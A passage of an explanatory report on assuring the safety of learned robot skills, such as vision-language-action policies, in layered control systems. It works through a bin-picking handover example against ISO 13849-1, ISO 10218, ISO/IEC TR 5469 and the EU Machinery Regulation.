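# Assuring the safety of learned robot skills in layered control systems

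## How does a robot with learned skills work, and how can it hurt people?

Robot safety assurance is the work of showing that a robot will not injure people beyond a level of risk that its users and the law accept. For decades, factories used fences to separate people from robots. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) explains that an engineer then had to show only that the fence kept people out, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. This approach has become less useful because manufacturers now sell arms that work within reach of people, and engineers increasingly train a robot's behaviour from data instead of programming it. The usual ways of certifying machine software start from a written description of its behaviour, and nobody has written one for a trained behaviour.

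For example, a robot arm on a bench in a small factory might pick metal parts out of a bin, one at a time, and hand each one to a worker, who fits it to a frame. The worker's hands would come within centimetres of the gripper several hundred times a shift, so a fence could not protect them.

### The layers of control

Robots of this kind mostly use hierarchical, or layered, control, in which a planner selects skills, skills produce commands, and low-level controllers drive the motors. A skill is a reusable behaviour with a start condition, a way of acting and an end condition. The arm needs four skills: reach, grasp, carry and hand over. The grasp skill can start when the open gripper is above a part, and it ends when the gripper holds the part firmly. A primitive command is a single low-level instruction, such as one joint velocity or torque, and moving a part from the bin to the worker's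 hand takes thousands of these commands.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Camera video, the worker's request, progress of the current skill | The next skill, such as "grasp part" | A few times a second, or slower |
| Skill | Camera images, joint angles, touch or force readings, the planner's instruction | Target positions or velocities for the joints | Tens to hundreds of times a second |
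| Motion controller | Joint targets, measured joint positions | Torque for each joint | About 1,000 times a second |
| Drives | Torque commands, motor current, shaft angle | Electric current in the motors | Several thousand times a second |
| Safety controller | Laser scanner, emergency stop button, its own speed measurement | Permission to move, or a stop | Every few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |

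The split between planner and skill exists because of speed. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, explains in *Helix* that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while networks that turn camera images directly into motion are fast but narrow. Its system therefore combines one of each. In the first version, from February 2025, the slow part ran about 7 to 9 times a second and the fast part 200 times, according to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later model with a third layer underneath, a network of 10 million parameters that sends commands to the joint actuators 1,000 times a second. In one demonstration, which resembles the bin-picking arm's task, the robot pulls small metal parts out of a cluttered box from Figure's own factory, using fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams.

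Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a good example of a planner. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it takes in text, images, video and audio and returns text. A developer registers the lower layers as "tools", which are software functions that the model can call. According to Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model plans the steps, hands the movement to a separate action model and uses the video feed to determine when one step is over and the next can begin.

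The safety controller is outside this chain. It is a separate, much simpler computer with its own sensors, and it can only stop or hold the arm. Engineers call a task such as "stop when someone crosses this line" a safety function, and standards define grades for how reliably the control system performs it.

A planner may also stop the robot when people are near. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the models' stop for approaching people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the ER 2 model card tells users to keep the robotics models out of work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The planner's stop is therefore a useful addition to the safety controller but can't replace it.

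### How a robot learns a skill

Robots most often learn skills from demonstrations. A person steers the arm by remote control through many handovers while a computer records, at each instant, the camera and joint-sensor readings and the person's command. Training then adjusts a neural network until its commands resemble the person's. The result is a learned policy, a function that turns observations into commands.

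Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write such a policy as π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l). This is the probability of action a at time t, given all observations o up to that time and an instruction l, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The standard training method, behaviour cloning, looks for the θ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ]

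The sum runs over the time steps of a demonstration, and E is the average over all demonstrations. L is small when the network gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. No term in L measures the force on a hand or the distance to a face. If the demonstrators were careful, the policy will probably move the arm carefully in similar situations, but the formula doesn't constrain what it does in others. The arm does drift into unfamiliar situations, because a small error leaves it in a position slightly unlike any in the data, where the next error is likely to be larger. Li and colleagues count this compounding of errors among the field's main safety problems.

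A safe demonstration does not guarantee that the robot's copy of it will be safe. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot achieved the goal, but its hand moved quite differently from the human's because its hand and grip were different. They conclude that engineers may have to repeat the safety assessment on the learned motion, even if the demonstrated motion passed.

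Reinforcement learning, the other route, works by trial and error. An engineer writes a reward function that gives points for desirable outcomes and deducts them for undesirable ones, and training searches for the policy that collects the most points over time. The policy has to try bad actions to learn to avoid them, which Eder and colleagues consider intolerable with a person in the workspace. Developers can avoid this problem by training in simulation. Figure trained the bottom layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied conditions. Developers also combine the two routes. In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence published a method that trains general-purpose policies further with reinforcement learning to raise their success rate and speed on real tasks. Rewarding speed can be dangerous. In the factory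 example, a robot trained to maximize parts delivered per hour could learn to hand them over roughly unless the engineer also rewards gentle handovers.

### Many skills in one network

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one large learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot motion. Li and colleagues describe three parts: a visual encoder that turns images into numerical features, a language model that combines these features with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the commands. Developers first train the visual and language parts on pictures and text from the internet, then tune the whole model on robot demonstrations. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

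Many VLAs output an action chunk, a sequence of future commands computed from a single observation. This makes the motion smoother, but it means the robot acts on an old picture. At 200 commands a second, a chunk of 100 commands lasts half a second. If the arm executes the whole chunk, a hand that enters the bin just after the camera took the picture does not affect the motion for that half second.

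In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the same network performs "grasp" and "hand over" under different instructions, instead of running a separate program for each. The skills often still have names one level up, since layered designs tend to keep skills as separate items at the top and continuous motion below, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*. Helix 02 is harder to inspect because its top layer passes the next one a string of numbers instead of a sentence.

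The field moves quickly. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a VLA, the planner ER 2, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the smaller VLA adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. A successor to the main VLA followed on 10 November, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents it as one model for everything from tabletop arms to full humanoids. Physical Intelligence had released π0.7 in April, and its *π0.7* (2026) reports first signs that the model recombines skills from different tasks to solve new ones. Runway, a company known for AI video, has taken a different approach, and its *Praxis-1* describes a model that learns from video to control real robots.

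Figure's newest model, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. A Korean forum post, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), notes that the objects were also new to the model but the chores were not, and that Figure had built a separate policy for each chore from a common base.

Developers mostly publish success rates, which are not evidence about injuries, because a robot can bruise someone while completing a delivery and a failed grasp can be harmless. The rates also vary a good deal. The small DeepMind model succeeded 53.3% and 75.6% of the time on two robots introduced only in the last stage of its training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts for its four-minute dishwasher demonstration of Helix 02, according to The Decoder's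 *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

### How the arm can injure the worker

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a sharp edge. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

The most obvious hazard is impact, such as when the worker leans in to look at the bin and the arm hits them. The energy of the blow is ½mv², so it rises in proportion to mass but with the square of speed. Five kilograms of moving arm carry 0.16 joules at a quarter of a metre per second and 2.5 joules, sixteen times as much, at one metre per second. The error can start in the carry skill, when the bin, part and worker are in an arrangement that was not in any demonstration and the policy moves the arm through the space where the worker's head is. If the arm was also too fast, the motion controller failed to enforce a limit. The harm also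 depends on the person. Eder and colleagues note that the force, duration and body region of a contact vary greatly between tasks and between people, which makes a general calculation difficult.

Clamping happens when the gripper closes on a finger or the forearm pins a hand against the rim of the bin. Low speed helps less here, because the hand can't move away and the motors keep pushing. The grasp skill can cause clamping if the policy mistakes a gloved finger for a part. A motion controller can also cause it while working exactly as designed. When the arm is blocked, it lags behind its target, and a position controller responds by increasing the torque, so the force on the hand rises until it reaches a limit.

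The part the robot is carrying can also injure a worker. It can fall on a foot because the grasp skill ended with a poor grip, or because the carry skill accelerated too hard for even a good grip to hold. A part with a sharp edge can cut the worker even when the arm moves slowly and presses lightly, so limits on the arm's speed and force don't remove that hazard. The error may lie in the handover skill, which presented the part edge first, or outside the control layers, with whoever put sharp parts in the bin. Eder and colleagues report that guidance for collaborative robots accordingly includes redesigning workpieces to make them smooth and light.

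The last case is a correct motion at the wrong moment. The gripper opens before the worker has hold of the part, or the arm sets off for the bin while the worker's hand is still in it. A stale action chunk sometimes causes this, but mostly the cause is the planner, which judges when a step is over. That judgement is still rough. When Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 on sorting video frames into five levels of task progress, it chose the right level 57.4% of the time. In a second test, it had to find the moment when a key event happens, and it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels almost half a metre in that time. Both tests used general tasks, so the results for a handover might be better or worse.

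Wrong timing is also the hardest of these errors for the lower layers to catch, because each command is within the limits on speed and force. The safety controller has no information about which step the task has reached, and it can't stop the arm whenever a person is near, since a handover requires a person to be near.

### Why code review does not work here

Engineers normally deal with such errors through verification, validation and certification. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether the system does what people need where they use it. A handover skill could meet its specification and still startle workers. Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a product meets a named standard or legal requirement.

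Verification of ordinary software relies heavily on review. Engineers write a requirement, such as "the gripper opens only after the worker pulls on the part with at least five newtons", and a programmer implements it. A reviewer who did not write the code finds the lines that open the gripper, checks the condition that must hold before they run, and confirms that a test covers it.

A reviewer of a learned skill has no written requirement to check it against and no readable code that implements it. The demonstrations imply a requirement, but only for the situations they contain, and they may conflict, for example if two demonstrators released the part at different moments. When Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with the bottom network of Helix 02, it replaced readable code with millions of numbers, none of which stands for "open the gripper". A reviewer can read the training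 program and may well find mistakes in it, but the program only describes how the computer searched for the behaviour, which is stored in the network's numbers.

Review surely never caught every fault in 109,504 lines of code either, and conventional assurance has always relied on testing as well. But a fault in written code, unlike one in a learned skill, has a location. A reviewer can point to it, and a programmer can correct it and work out what else the correction affects.

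Eder and colleagues also argue that traditional methods assume assessors receive the system in its final form and can predict every condition it will meet. Neither assumption holds for a robot that learns a new task on the factory floor. Since October 2026, customers of Physical Intelligence have been able to upload their own data, fine-tune the company's models and run them on their own robots, so the factory may be the last party to change a robot's behaviour.

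The missing requirement is the easier of the reviewer's two problems to solve. Probably no one can fully specify a good grasp for every part in every heap, but safety requires much less, such as "the gripper stays closed until the worker holds the part" or "the arm moves slowly while a hand is in the bin". People can write such requirements, and a set of them for one skill makes up a skill contract. The contract gives the reviewer requirements to check the skill against, but the reviewer still has no readable program to examine.

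## What do robot safety standards require?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on correctly working control equipment, such as the scanner and switches that stop an arm when someone comes too close. Functional safety standards deal mainly with this equipment and much less with the program that runs the machine's normal operation. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) divides a machine's control system into safety-related parts and the rest, which is usually much larger and only performs normal operation.

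Four international standards matter most for an industrial arm. ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce risk on any machine. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover the design of safety-related control systems, and a manufacturer may use either. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot's manufacturer and another for the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace. ISO 10218 takes precedence where it conflicts with the general standards.

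### From a hazard to a required performance level

A risk assessment under ISO 12100 starts by determining the machine's limits. In *Machine Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) says these include the users and their training, the space the machine can reach, its service life and the materials it handles. The assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse. At the bin-picking bench, a worker will eventually reach into the bin to free a jammed part while the arm is running, so the designer has to plan for it.

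The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each from its severity and probability, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer must first try to remove the hazard by design, for example by smoothing edges or choosing a lighter arm. Safeguards come next, such as a scanner that stops the arm. Warnings, training and gloves come last, for whatever risk remains. The designer repeats the assessment after each round of changes, because a remedy can create a new hazard.

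A safeguard that relies on control equipment is a safety function. It has to reach or keep a safe state when a specific hazardous event occurs. For example, "Stop the arm when a hand enters the bin" needs a sensor to detect the hand, a logic unit to evaluate the signal and a switch to stop the motors. The wording of the function affects its calculated reliability, because the failure probabilities of all its parts add up. Hauke and colleagues describe a guard door that stops five drives, of which only two can hurt a person standing at the door. If the designer writes the function as "stop all five", the other three drives add to its calculated failure probability even though they can't hurt that person.

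Each safety function then gets a required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO 13849-1 derives it from the severity of the injury, the person's exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm:

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally reversible | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight, normally reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
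| Serious, normally irreversible | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious, normally irreversible | Frequent or long | d | e |

Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. The worker at the bench does so several hundred times a shift, and a blow to the eye could do permanent damage. The required level is therefore d if the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to pull away, and e if it doesn't.

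The designer has to judge avoidance by physical means alone, since control components can fail. Hauke and colleagues give the example of rollers that normally move towards the operator's hand and so can't trap it, but could draw the hand in if a fault reversed them. By the same reasoning, the designer of the bin-picking cell can't lower the level just because the carry skill has always steered around people so far.

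ISO 13849-1 allows the required performance level to be reduced by one level if reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines show that the hazardous event is improbable. A newly trained skill has little of either, so this reduction would be hard to justify.

IEC 62061 instead uses a points system and safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3. In Lundteigen's version of its table, a lost finger scores 3 for severity. Hourly exposure scores 5, a "possible" event scores 3, and "rarely" avoidable harm scores 3, for a total of 11. A severity score of 3 and a total of 11 require SIL 2, which corresponds to performance level d.

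### What a performance level measures

A performance level (PL) corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure of the safety function per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when needed. A scanner fault that stops the arm unnecessarily is not a dangerous failure.

| PL | PFHD (per hour) | Mean time between dangerous failures at the upper limit | SIL |
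|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | About 1 year | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3 |

The years in the table assume continuous operation. The PFHD depends on how often the components fail, how the designer arranges them, and how many failures the system detects in time.

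A component's life often depends on how frequently it is used. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw whose door operates a sensor and a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that cuts the motor's power. Together, the sensor and contactor have a mean time to dangerous failure of almost 50,000 years if the operator opens the door once a day, but 52 years if the door opens every minute for 16 hours a day. The second case is closer to the bin-picking bench, where a worker may trigger a single sensor hundreds of times a shift.

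The arrangement of the components determines the category. A channel is one complete path from sensor to switch, and a function may have one or two. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect. With 99% coverage, only one dangerous failure in a hundred stays hidden until someone needs the function. Lundteigen gives the highest level that each category can reach under the simplified method of ISO 13849-1:

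| Category | Structure | Diagnostic coverage | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | None required | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | None required | c |
| 2 | One channel, tested at suitable intervals | 60% to under 99% | d |
| 3 | Two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the function | 60% to under 99% | d |
| 4 | Two channels, with protection against accumulated faults | At least 99% | e |

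A second channel helps only if the two don't fail together. Engineers call a failure that hits both, such as one caused by heat or a voltage surge, a common-cause failure. For two channels that each have a rate λ of undetected dangerous failures, an inspection interval T and a share β of common-cause failures, IEC 62061 uses roughly this formula:

PFHD = ((1 − β)λ)² T + βλ

Suppose λ is one failure in a million hours and engineers inspect both channels once a year. If β were zero, the PFHD would be about 9 × 10⁻⁹, which meets PL e. If β is 10%, the PFHD rises to 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, which meets only PL d, and almost all of that rate comes from common causes. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer scores the measures against common-cause failures, and a redundant system needs at least 65 points.

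Finally, engineers validate each function by analysing the design and, where analysis isn't enough, by testing. If a function achieves a lower level than required, they revise its design.

### A worked example: the Siemens emergency stop

Siemens has published figures for an emergency stop in which a button signals a safety controller, which then opens two contactors. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use this example as a reference for their work on legged machines.

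| Subsystem | Equipment | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller, input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ISO total is less than a thirteenth of the ceiling for PL e. It corresponds to about one dangerous failure a year among 15,500 such systems in constant service. Two thirds of the total comes from the controller: 2 × 10⁻⁹ each from the processor and the output module, and 1 × 10⁻⁹ from the input module.

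The same contactors are rated five times worse under IEC 62061. Both methods still give their top grade, so the grade is probably more trustworthy than the numbers it is based on.

Opening the contactors removes the motors' power at once, which is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake under power and lose it afterwards. In a category 2 stop, they brake and then hold their position under power while a safety function monitors the standstill. These stop categories are unrelated to the architecture categories B to 4. An arm can sag under its own weight when the power goes, so the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires it to hold a safe position after a power failure.

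### Failures that PFHD leaves out

PFHD covers random hardware failures, such as a contact that welds shut or a transistor that burns out. Engineers can estimate the rate of these failures from experience with many identical parts. A systematic failure originates in design or development and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. If a programmer enters a speed limit of 2.5 metres per second instead of 0.25, every robot with that setting has the fault from the start, and so does a second channel with the same setting.

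Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure figures don't help if the designer neglects the basics. In one of their examples, two ordinary controllers back each other up, but a power surge could still cause a systematic failure of both.

The standards deal with systematic failures mainly through rules for the development process. Engineers write a specification of the safety functions, and preferably someone outside the project checks it for gaps and contradictions. They design the software in modules, test it in stages from single modules up to the complete function, and document each change. Some measures are built into the product, such as self-tests or two channels of different design. A low PFHD isn't enough to claim a performance level, because the developer also has to show that these measures are in place.

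The errors of a learned skill are systematic failures. A policy that mistakes a gloved finger for a part will tend to do so again whenever the camera captures a similar image, and component failure rates don't account for this error because it doesn't result from wear.

### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause. The design chapter in part 1, which is for manufacturers, has roughly tripled in length, while the risk assessment chapter has shrunk to a single requirement to follow ISO 12100.

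The 2011 edition of part 1 required PL d for the safety functions of all robots. The new edition divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and its safety functions need only PL b. Every other robot is in Class II and needs PL d, including a light bin-picking arm that moves at 500 millimetres per second.

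The new edition also has a binding table of safety functions that lists what triggers each one and what result it must produce. It adds monitored standstill, limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and an interlock against unintended restarts, and it defines speed monitoring and software limits on the robot's space more fully. Changing a number in a settings menu can disable such a function, so manufacturers have to protect the settings, for instance with checksums that reveal an altered value. Both parts now also require an assessment of cyber threats, because an intruder who switches off a speed limit creates a physical hazard.

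ISO 10218 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It now refers to collaborative applications, which include the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. This suits the bin-picking example, where the same arm might be acceptable when handling plastic caps but dangerous when handling sharp brackets.

Part 2, for integrators, now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share space with people. The specification's formula for the distance between person and robot is now binding. Its force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are still in an informative annex, but the main text refers to them. Integrators must also measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs even for simple applications.

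ISO 10218 still excludes service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home, so it would not cover a household humanoid sold to make beds.

### Keeping a distance and limiting force

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops so that the two can't touch while it is moving. The robot has to start braking while there is still room for everything that happens before it is at rest. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the classical rule as a maximum speed for the robot. Solved for the distance S, with steady braking, it becomes:

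S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time of the sensors and controller, T_s is the time the robot takes to brake to a stop, and C is a fixed allowance for things like measurement error and a hand the sensor has not yet detected.

Suppose a person walks towards the bin-picking arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowances total 0.2 metres.

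- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The arm covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before it begins to brake.
- While braking, it covers ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 metres.
- With the allowance of 0.2 metres, S is 0.965 metres.

The arm must therefore begin to stop when the person is still almost a metre away. Most of that distance is due to the person's movement, so slowing the arm helps less than one might expect. Even an arm that barely moves would need 0.36 metres to cover the reaction time and the allowance. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 centimetres. A fast reach also increases the distance. Ding and colleagues cite 2 metres per second as the standard value for a hand or arm, which would bring S to 1.125 metres.

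The classical rule can greatly reduce productivity. In a simulated pick-and-place task that lasted 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues found that the rule slowed the arm to 15% of its planned pace on average, and the arm completed 41 laps. With a controller that could also steer it away from the person, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed from its path.

Speed and separation monitoring could protect the worker while the arm reaches into the bin and carries a part, but a handover brings the worker's hand and the gripper together. The arm can wait at a monitored standstill while the worker takes the part. If the arm has to move during the handover, the integrator needs power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it below the limits for the area of the body touched.

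ISO 10218-2 classifies an impact as transient contact if the body part can recoil, and clamping as quasi-static contact. The integrator has to consider pressure as well as force. A push of 50 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 500 through an edge of 0.1 square centimetres. Rounded edges and soft, broad surfaces therefore make the same force less harmful. The 2025 edition also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head.

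All these functions limit physical quantities. The standard motor-drive functions that Hauke and colleagues list also limit speed, torque, position, acceleration and direction. A speed limit of half a metre per second applies whether the arm is delivering a part or going back for the next one, and engineers can certify it without knowing how the arm learned to do either. But a gripper that opens too early breaks none of these limits. ISO 10218 defines a "collaborative task" and requires the integrator to include the task program in the risk assessment. However, performance levels apply to safety functions, and the standards have no category for a skill such as "hand over".

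## Where do standards and law place learned behaviour?

The robot standards have no category for a learned skill, but a more general document does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, covers AI in and around the safety functions of any equipment. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

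According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI along two axes. The usage level describes the AI's role in relation to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the bin-picking bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides whether to stop the arm for a hand |
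| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but can't make its decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of a failing scanner and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the speed monitor |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related function that can't decide automatically | A model helps design a warning display |
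| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A skill's errors often trigger the safety stop |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and, because of sufficient separation, can't affect one | A skill runs on its own computer, with no access to the safety controller |

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods for the rest. In class III, engineers can't identify requirements and methods to fill the gaps in existing standards.

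One product can contain components of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, because programmers can review them like any other code, while the trained model itself is more likely to be class II or III. A learned model can even be class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify after training. A vision-language-action model is far too complex for that, so class III is probably the right starting assumption.

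The two axes together determine what engineers should do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards' concepts plus additional requirements, which depend on the usage level | No adequate set of methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards |

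At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows the AI to learn only during development, but at level D the AI may also keep learning while the machine is in use. TR 5469 explains in its introduction that learning is restricted because continued learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

A class III component can therefore be used only at level D, where the separate safety functions must control the risk whatever the component does.

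### Finding the additional requirements

For class II, engineers still have to work out the additional requirements. TR 5469 suggests looking at three stages of an AI system: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, find methods that can achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the result. They then make an overall argument, which can take the form of a safety case, linking these criteria to a general rule for tolerable risk, such as "as low as reasonably practicable".

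For a network that detects hands, engineers might require the data to include images of every type of glove in the factory. They might also require training to ensure that small changes in lighting don't alter the network's answer, and set a level of output uncertainty above which the arm has to stop. Each requirement is testable, but together they may still leave out a situation that nobody thought of.

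### Three versions of the handover skill

Suppose an integrator has a single network that performs the handover and can install it in three ways.

In the most cautious design, certified functions limit the arm's speed and force, and a scanner stops the arm if the worker leans in. The network runs on a separate computer and can't change the settings of these safety functions. This design is level D, so the integrator needs evidence for the safety functions and for their separation from the network, but not for the network itself, which could be class III and could keep learning during operation.

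Even when it runs on a separate computer, the skill might interfere with a safety function. It might block the scanner's view with a large part, or lift two parts at once, so that the arm takes longer to stop than the integrator assumed. The integrator has to rule out such effects before claiming level D. The classification covers only existing safety functions. If no function prevents the gripper from opening too early, a skill at level D can still drop a part on someone's foot, and the risk assessment under ISO 12100 has to deal with that separately.

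In another design, the safety functions are the same, but the skill's errors affect how often they must act. This is level C, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example. Suppose the policy often moves too fast and trips the speed monitor 50 times a shift instead of once. Every stop wears the contactors, so they fail sooner, as in Lundteigen's circular saw example. The integrator therefore needs evidence about the network, such as an upper limit on stops per hour. A class III network has no known route to acceptance at this level.

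On a strict reading, most skills would fall under level C, since almost any policy that moves an arm can trip a speed limit. An integrator could probably still justify level D by designing the safety functions for a skill that misbehaves constantly. The skill's actual error rate would then not affect the calculation.

In the design that relies most on learning, the skill itself detects whether a hand is in the way before the gripper closes, with no other check. The skill's network is then part of a safety function and makes decisions automatically, which is level A1. The network must be class I or II, its learning must end before the robot goes into service, and the safety function must meet performance level d or e.

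A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. At 320 handovers in an eight-hour shift, the network makes 40 judgements an hour. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the same limit applied to wrong judgements and a hand were in the way at every handover, the network would have to miss fewer than one hand in 40 million handovers, or one in 125,000 shifts. PFHD doesn't count such errors, because they are systematic, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.

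The integrator might try to avoid level A1 by having the worker approve each handover. TR 5469 warns that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

All three designs use the same network, with the same training data and success rate, but the evidence needed to show that it is safe ranges from almost none to more than anyone may be able to collect, depending on the network's role. The integrator decides that role, so a developer that sells a general-purpose policy can't declare it safe for every customer.

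The same reasoning applies to Google DeepMind's planner that halts a humanoid when people are near. The planner fits level C when it is an extra precaution alongside a certified stop, because that level includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. If an integrator removed the certified stop, the planner would move to level A1 without any change to its software.

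### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the report. Part 1 will contain requirements instead of guidance. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI used to design and verify safety functions. Engineers will have to use it together with the existing standards, so it would not replace ISO 13849-1.

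ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples of application. Its catalogue entry shows that a vote on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and lists no later stage. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft, and its text can still change considerably, so an integrator can't yet claim conformity with a finished specification.

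### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law, by contrast, depends more on whether the AI keeps learning than on its role. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and will apply from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that changes to other AI rules have not postponed that date. It also reports that a buyers' guide examined five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found that ISO had not yet published any of them.

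Every machine must meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. Manufacturers normally assess this themselves. If they follow harmonised standards, which are voluntary, their machines are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. For a few higher-risk categories, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments.

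The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Four are familiar mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The two new categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A machine does not need a second assessment merely because it contains a separately sold component that a notified body has already assessed.

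The rule applies only to learning systems that ensure safety functions. A handover skill at level D or C therefore doesn't need a notified body under this rule, even if it learns every day. A skill that itself determines whether a hand is in the way does perform a safety function, so whether it needs a notified body depends on whether it is "self-evolving".

### Is a frozen policy self-evolving?

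The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The best guidance is in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Most robot policies are frozen, meaning their parameters no longer change after training. A frozen policy cannot learn, so it meets the first half of this description, but it arguably fails the second because nobody programmed its behaviour.

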